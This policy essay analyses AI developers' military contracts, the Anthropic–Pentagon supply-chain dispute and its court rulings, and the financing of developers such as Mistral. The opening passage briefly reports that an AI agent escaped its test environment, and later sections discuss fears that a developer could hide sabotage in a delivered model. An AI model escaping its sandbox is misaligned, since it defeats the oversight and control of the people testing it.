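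OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after another agent escaped its test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It hasn't quantified the competitive disadvantage, and it might have needed to pause for its own security anyway. Pachocki also published OpenAI's internal perplexity scores. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks the company for publishing them and quotes Pachocki's admission that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

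The proposed capability limits don't cost OpenAI anything yet. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. A limit well above anything OpenAI plans to build in the next two years would hardly affect it, but one just above its current models could leave it paying for data centers planned for much more powerful models. OpenAI would still need plenty of computing to serve its existing customers.

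Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but is wary of taking Anthropic's sacrifices at face value. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice for reasons outsiders can't easily see. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. In January, when the six weeks end, Anthropic must decide whether the security work is finished, which will be its next chance to show that it is willing to make such sacrifices.

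## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a contract term that would have let the Pentagon use its Claude models for anything the law allows, and it lost business as a result. The Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of sensitive government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. The lawsuits made private emails and an internal Pentagon memo public, and these documents are direct evidence of how the government tried to change Anthropic's position.

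### What Anthropic accepted

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work.

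Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The appeals court in Washington gives an example of the latter in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026): Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launches the strike. (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.)

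These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

The limits also allowed many lethal uses. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about an airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He said Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, but that such a use would not have violated the company's limits.

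### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Press reports usually call this the "all lawful purposes" clause. In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services and promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

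Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions at the Pentagon's request but kept the two exceptions. The fight that followed makes this concession easy to overlook. Anthropic may have thought the restrictions it gave up were unnecessary, but it had kept them until the Pentagon objected.

Amodei argued over the rest by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from early December to early March. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to control them, and a mistake could kill people. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, he wrote, AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law would therefore protect Americans less than it seems to. For example, an agency that lawfully bought location records on millions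 of people might lack the staff to read them, but an AI model could turn them into a file on each person.

The talks failed in the last week of February. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

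Amodei published his refusal on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the transition.

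A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier's unelected executives should not add their own limits on what the military may do. Congress and the courts already set such limits, and voters can replace the president who commands the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

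Contractual limits are also hard to apply in practice because people disagree about what they cover. Suppose Claude helps defend a ship against a swarm of attack boats, and a sailor approves each group of targets rather than each shot. The crew would have only seconds to decide whether that is autonomous warfare, a question lawyers could argue over for weeks.

The Pentagon pointed to three incidents to show that the problem was real:

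- According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception.
- During a military operation, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor.
- In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The phone call is the most convincing of these. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during a battle, even if Anthropic meant the offer to be flexible. The other two are weaker. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

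In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that results when the maker of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it.

This is a good argument for buying from another supplier. Anthropic and Lin both accepted that the Pentagon could do that, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the argument doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs also had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor shouldn't use it for unrelated work.

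Critics also ask how Anthropic could be both so useful that the government might compel it to supply Claude and so dangerous that nobody in the military should use it. Heavy dependence on one supplier could explain both views, since it gives a military more reason to worry about that supplier's cooperation. Michael's March 4 email is harder to explain, because officials don't usually rush to sign a contract with a company they believe might sabotage them.

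### One company, two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts ruled on the matter. Anthropic (2026) stressed the distinction in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The older law, section 3252, covers the military's most sensitive information systems. Challenges to designations under it go to an ordinary trial court, in this case Lin's in San Francisco. Challenges under the newer law, section 4713, which dates from 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

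| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk must come from | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| That person might | sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation | April 8: the D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: Lin finds it unlawful | September 25: the D.C. Circuit upholds it, 2–1 |

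It is a stretch to call an American company with a top-secret clearance an "adversary" because it wouldn't sign a contract, but "any person" plainly includes Anthropic. A judge might also decide that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates how it works.

Lin's case also covered more than the designation itself. It included Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, neither of which Section 3252 authorized. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, an exclusion that is much easier to defend as a purchasing decision.

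### The early rulings

Lin's March injunction restored the position as it had been before Trump's post. It didn't require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude.

Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges said the legal questions were "novel and difficult" and, without trying to answer them, compared the harm to each side. They thought it would be worse for a court to manage the government's supply of AI during a war with Iran than for Anthropic to lose money, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

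They also asked both sides how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, which turned out to be a central question. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that this was impossible because a delivered model doesn't change and the company can't access the military's systems to alter it or shut it down. The government's lawyers then dropped the claim.

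They argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model before delivery. The Pentagon tests every new version, but Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao seemed to agree at the appeals court hearing in May, where she called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

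This argument doesn't distinguish Anthropic from other AI developers. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity alone made a model a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon couldn't use OpenAI's or Google's models either. The difference was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic. The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had lost that trust.

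### Criticism or contract

Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids. Her best evidence was Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also pointed out that the Pentagon had worked happily with Anthropic under the same two restrictions for two years, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

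The D.C. Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had nonetheless given it a contract in 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon kept negotiating, and acted only after Anthropic had refused the clause. Katsas called the heart of the dispute "contractual", in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had no fair chance to respond.

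Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI safety didn't provoke the designation. It is weaker evidence about the public refusal of February 26, because Anthropic rejected the clause and criticized the Pentagon in the same statement. The government acted a day later, so the timing doesn't show whether it was responding to the rejection or the criticism.

The courts' different legal tests may have decided the question. Under the rule Lin applied, once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove it would have done the same anyway. Under his court's rule, as Katsas described it, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When two possible causes arise on the same day, it is hard to prove which one mattered, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

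The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented on the meaning of the statute and didn't decide the free speech question. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems to fit the statute better, because its list of risks begins with sabotage and malicious functions.

 

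Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's statements describe different threats.

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, and had removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data.

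The section 4713 designation remained in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

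Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin's August ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. That ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would probably appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

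Other parts of the government never fully broke with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's new Mythos model, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Two months later, the administration made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its newest models. Officials evidently wanted both Anthropic's technology and more control over it.

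### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, a little over 1% of the company's annualized revenue of nearly $9 billion in late 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in the contract's full value of $200 million in just over a day.

Anthropic told Lin that the wider measures could cost it far more, eliminating 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients and reducing its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

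The estimate that Anthropic could lose billions assumed that every measure would stand, but Lin blocked most of them within a month. Anthropic also made the estimate while trying to prove it had been harmed. On March 5, Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate, because he was describing the formal designation, which is much narrower than Hegseth's post. Even a $3 billion loss would equal only about 16 days of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

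The dispute also reportedly led 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., to abandon an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic still raised $65 billion from other investors that May, while the Pentagon's designation was in force.

Some of the publicity helped Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's April order quotes Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. Nobody has calculated whether the customers Anthropic gained were worth more than those it lost, but its growth in 2026 makes it hard to argue that the refusal badly damaged its business.

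### The threat to Anthropic's suppliers

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was the most dangerous measure for the company's data centers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing, and Google also guarantees rent at some of Anthropic's sites. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could replace a $200 million customer, but it would struggle to train or sell Claude without its cloud suppliers.

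The government soon retreated from that reading. According to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told Lin in March that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic wasn't a formal subcontractor.

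Still, for almost four weeks before Lin's injunction, lenders and suppliers couldn't be sure from Hegseth's post how far the ban went. Anthropic had avoided federal land and loans, but the administration threatened its infrastructure through the companies that provide it. Private financing protects a developer less than it seems to if the financiers also depend on the government.

### What other developers could infer

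The two courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech or for refusing to sign a contract. This difference matters less for other developers than for constitutional law, because a contract term is also a policy position. On either court's account, officials penalized Anthropic for its position on military use, and Anthropic kept that position.

Anthropic could withstand the dispute because the Pentagon provided about 1% of its revenue and investors were eager to give it money. A start-up that earned 40% of its revenue from defense contractors might not survive the same designation long enough to win in court. A developer waiting for federal power plants would also have more to lose than Anthropic did. The case shows that a developer that depends little on the government can refuse it, but not what a much more dependent developer would do.

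Going to court only partly helped Anthropic. Lin's injunction protected its other business, but no judge ordered the Pentagon to take Claude back, and by October the department had removed it. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The military can easily replace a developer that refuses its terms if a competitor will accept them, so each developer has less reason to expect that refusing will change anything.

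The rulings also give developers different reasons to be cautious. A developer who believes Lin's account might conclude that objecting in private is safer, since she thought the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. One who follows the D.C. Circuit might instead conclude that public advocacy is safe but refusing an important contract term isn't. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

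Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in their personal capacities, and several trade associations also filed in support. Lin cited 38 people working in AI who said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Their willingness to sign shows that those actions didn't silence everyone, but an executive waiting for a federal permit has more to lose than an employee signing a brief.

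## Military policies at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the contract clause that Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon can use their models on its classified networks. Meta has announced no such agreement, but in 2024 it began allowing American defense agencies to use its models. Three of the four companies have dropped or narrowed earlier rules against military work.

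Google and Meta are the most useful comparison with OpenAI because their huge advertising profits make them less dependent on outside money for data centers. Both loosened their military rules about a year after OpenAI did. If developers loosen these rules because they need outside money, Google and Meta should have waited much longer.

| Developer | Earlier rule | When it changed | Agreement on classified use |
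|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | January 2024 | February 2026 |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | November 2024, for US agencies and their contractors | None announced |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| xAI | No known ban | | February 2026 |

### OpenAI's first steps

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its general ban on military use but still prohibited users from developing weapons or hurting people. The new policy allowed projects such as the cybersecurity tools OpenAI was building with the Pentagon. That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, to improve systems that defend troops against drones.

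The first of these changes is hard to attribute to government-backed data centers, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing at the time and Stargate was not announced until a year later. It is less clear whether such data centers influenced the Anduril deal. The deal came seven weeks before Stargate was announced at the White House, but OpenAI had already been working on the project for months.

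The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in July 2025. Documents released through a lawsuit and described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that, besides selling software, the developers agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could get briefings on military operations and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Regular contact like this could bring the views of executives and officials closer together, whether or not a developer needs help with a data center.

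### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement with the Department of War on February 27, 2026, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". Anthropic had asked for the first two restrictions.

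The contract nonetheless lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and its limit on weapons is narrower than the red line suggests. It bars the models from controlling autonomous weapons on their own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. She also asked him how officials decide what counts as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Pentagon's directive calls for. Anthropic had wanted an exception that didn't depend on the law or on Pentagon policy.

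OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. The published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites a dated version of the directive, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the wording of its contract. Its models run in the cloud, where the company controls the safety filters and can check for forbidden uses, and OpenAI employees with security clearances help the military use them. Anthropic had no comparable way to see what the military asked Claude to do. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. That may be true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets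 for a weapon that stays connected. The strength of these controls therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI's oversight works in practice, but the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract.

OpenAI quickly strengthened the deal's limit on surveillance. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the deal set off dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and that at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. On March 2, the company published new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the military buys. The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence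 agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The new wording covers much of Amodei's concern that existing law doesn't prevent mass surveillance. Strangely, the Pentagon gave OpenAI this protection days after punishing Anthropic over a similar demand. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other developers terms he hadn't offered Anthropic.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract that called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom turns down a military request. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. OpenAI says the text was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final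 contract, then retracted this hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, it turned down a Pentagon demand and kept the contract while it wanted a lot from the administration.

### Google from Maven to Gemini

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google was a contractor. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic continued the work on Maven, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), and the project is now a permanent military program.

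Google removed its pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google took one of the $200 million contracts that July. In December its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

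In late April 2026, Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 560 employees had just signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. By early May, about a thousand had signed.

Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's. They say its technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI reads the contract as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block lawful government use, while OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards. Bullock also cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract is known than of Google's, so unpublished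 clauses could undermine OpenAI's assurances.

Google still turns down some military work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Because $100 million is little money for Google, this is weak evidence of restraint, but it suggests that people inside the company can still stop a project.

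Protest had much less effect at Google in 2026 than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists people used to organize. Management told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "shameful". OpenAI's customers joined the protest there, and its contract changed within days.

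### Meta and xAI

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its license banned military use until November 2024, when it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* calls this a major policy change. Three days before the exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model. Meta's ban evidently couldn't stop a foreign military from using Llama, but it discouraged American contractors, who had to worry about breaking the license.

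Meta has less to negotiate with the Pentagon than OpenAI does. Once a contractor has Llama on its own computers, Meta can't monitor the model or switch it off. Meta is also missing from the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 announcement of deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

Meta has an indirect interest in defense work through Scale AI, a data company in which it bought a large stake in 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract, five times the size of a September 2025 contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

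xAI had no company pledge to withdraw, though Elon Musk had personally promised in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. It won its 2025 contract while Musk and Trump were feuding in public, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* points out, so a friendly relationship with the president wasn't a condition. xAI agreed to classified use in February 2026, days before Anthropic's deadline. It is now part of SpaceX, a rocket company with large military contracts of its own, which gives it more reason than most developers to keep the Pentagon happy.

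The military used Grok, xAI's model, in Maven during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a court filing that the system had supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. The filing became public in June 2026, while the Justice Department was fighting a lawsuit over a data center. If the government was citing Grok's role in the war to protect the data center, military work was helping xAI keep its infrastructure. People who worry about government influence usually worry that help with infrastructure will make developers more willing to do military work.

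Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, for sensitive but unclassified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in September that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael had an obvious reason to praise the replacements, but he also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever happened with Anthropic. With several suppliers on its networks, the Pentagon can do without one that insists on limits. Officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.

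### Do Google and Meta still pay their own way?

When Google and Meta changed their rules, they could easily pay for their own data centers. In 2024, each took in more than twice as much cash from its operations as it spent on buildings, chips and other equipment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $125 billion and spent $52.5 billion, while Meta took in $91 billion and spent $39 billion.

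By 2026, it was only partly true that Alphabet and Meta could fund their spending from their own operations. At the start of the year, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, more than the $165 billion in cash its operations had produced in 2025. Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, and its operations had produced about $116 billion. Both companies were also borrowing heavily, and Blue Owl owned most of Meta's Hyperion site.

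Google's classified agreement therefore came after it began using more outside money. But investors lend to Google based on its own credit, and it is rich enough to guarantee the rent at some of Anthropic's data centers. It didn't need a government backstop in April 2026, and it had even less need for one in February 2025, when it dropped its pledge against weapons.

As far as the published terms show, Anthropic refused the clause, OpenAI accepted it with some limits, and Google accepted it with weaker ones. This is nearly the opposite of the order we would expect if dependence on outside money made developers give in to the Pentagon. Google, which depends on it least, would then have the strictest contract, and OpenAI and Anthropic the loosest. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but Google's case shows that a developer can loosen its rules without needing outside money.

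A company that finances its own data centers can still be vulnerable to government pressure. In early 2025, Google and Meta were both fighting federal antitrust suits that could have broken up parts of their businesses. Google also sells cloud services to federal agencies, and it reportedly asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the power at PORTS-Pike. As Nolan notes, Google could also argue that refusing the Pentagon's language carried serious legal and business risks. Anthropic's treatment had shown what those risks were. Google and Meta are therefore a good test of whether data center financing drives the change, though they are of little use for testing whether fear of the government does.

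### Rival explanations

The developers' military policies changed in two ways, and the same causes don't explain both. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google became willing to work with the military. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI allowed it to use their models for any lawful purpose.

Current revenue does little to explain OpenAI's or Google's military policy. Each of the 2025 contracts is worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue and a far smaller share of Google's. The hope of future revenue is a more plausible explanation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculates that nine AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, which is still under 1% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over the past decade, which suggests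 they are seeking military business more than yielding to government pressure.

Executives often cite rivalry with China to explain these changes. OpenAI says the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI, and Google and Meta made similar arguments. Within weeks of Meta's change, Fortune (2024) described the United States and China as "locked in battle for AI supremacy". The rivalry is a reason to supply the American military, so it probably did matter to the first change, although it is also a convenient argument for a company that wants the business anyway. It doesn't explain the second change, because competing with China gives companies little reason to give up limits on surveillance of Americans.

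The war in Ukraine fits a gradual shift in attitudes, but it can't explain the timing of any one decision, because Russia invaded in February 2022, almost two years before OpenAI changed its policy. The war showed how much cheap drones and good software matter in modern warfare, and OpenAI's work with Anduril addressed the threat from such drones. Investors' attitudes changed too, with venture capital for defense technology rising from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Silicon Valley's taboo against working with the Pentagon had fallen away.

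Trump's return to office cannot have caused the first change at OpenAI or Meta, because OpenAI dropped its ban on military use under Biden and Meta opened Llama to military use the day before the 2024 election. Google made its change two weeks after the inauguration. But the second change came almost directly from the administration. Within four months of Hegseth's January 2026 memo, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to its "any lawful use" standard.

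Leaders' own beliefs are the hardest cause to judge. Some executives clearly mean what they say about national defense. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, and Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, were sworn into an Army unit for technology executives. But Hassabis and Musk signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and both now run organizations that supply the Pentagon without a firm ban on such weapons. They may have changed their minds about the danger, or decided that a pledge few others honored wasn't worth keeping.

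The comparison could change as more contracts come out. In September, The Intercept was waiting for Google's and xAI's classified agreements, and Warren had asked for the full terms of all eight companies' deals. If OpenAI's unpublished clauses are looser than Google's, dependence on outside money is again a plausible reason for the difference.

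## Mistral and state-backed computing in Europe

The French government openly treats Mistral as a national champion, a company that a state promotes because it wants a domestic industry. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in it, President Emmanuel Macron promotes it, and the French armed forces use its models. If government support makes developers agree with governments, Mistral should be a clear example. But France was already arguing for Mistral's position on AI regulation in 2023, 18 months before Bpifrance agreed to build a data center with the company.

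### How Mistral pays for computing

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion (about $24 billion), according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026). Investors had valued OpenAI at 35 times as much in March. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, but most of the company's money is private. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has been its largest shareholder since 2025.

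Mistral also took out an $830 million loan in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data center, as Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros*. In July, Microsoft committed to a deal worth several billion dollars to use part of the computing capacity that Mistral is developing in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

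Microsoft's commitment should help Mistral borrow, much as Oracle's lease helped the owners of the Abilene data center. It also leaves Mistral relying on one American company for revenue and another for chips. If the US restricted chip exports to France, Mistral would probably suffer more than if Bpifrance sold its shares.

### The campus at Fouju

In May 2025, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX announced a joint venture, Campus AI, in a press release that École Polytechnique published as *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). The venture plans a 1.4-gigawatt data center campus at Fouju, a village of 650 people outside Paris. MGX also owns shares in three American AI developers.

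The grid operator RTE signed a fast-track connection contract in January 2026 (RTE, 2026). RTE is to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. The partners have appointed the French builder Eiffage. According to World Construction Network, the site covers about 70 hectares and will have up to 12 data center buildings, with the first phases operating from 2028.

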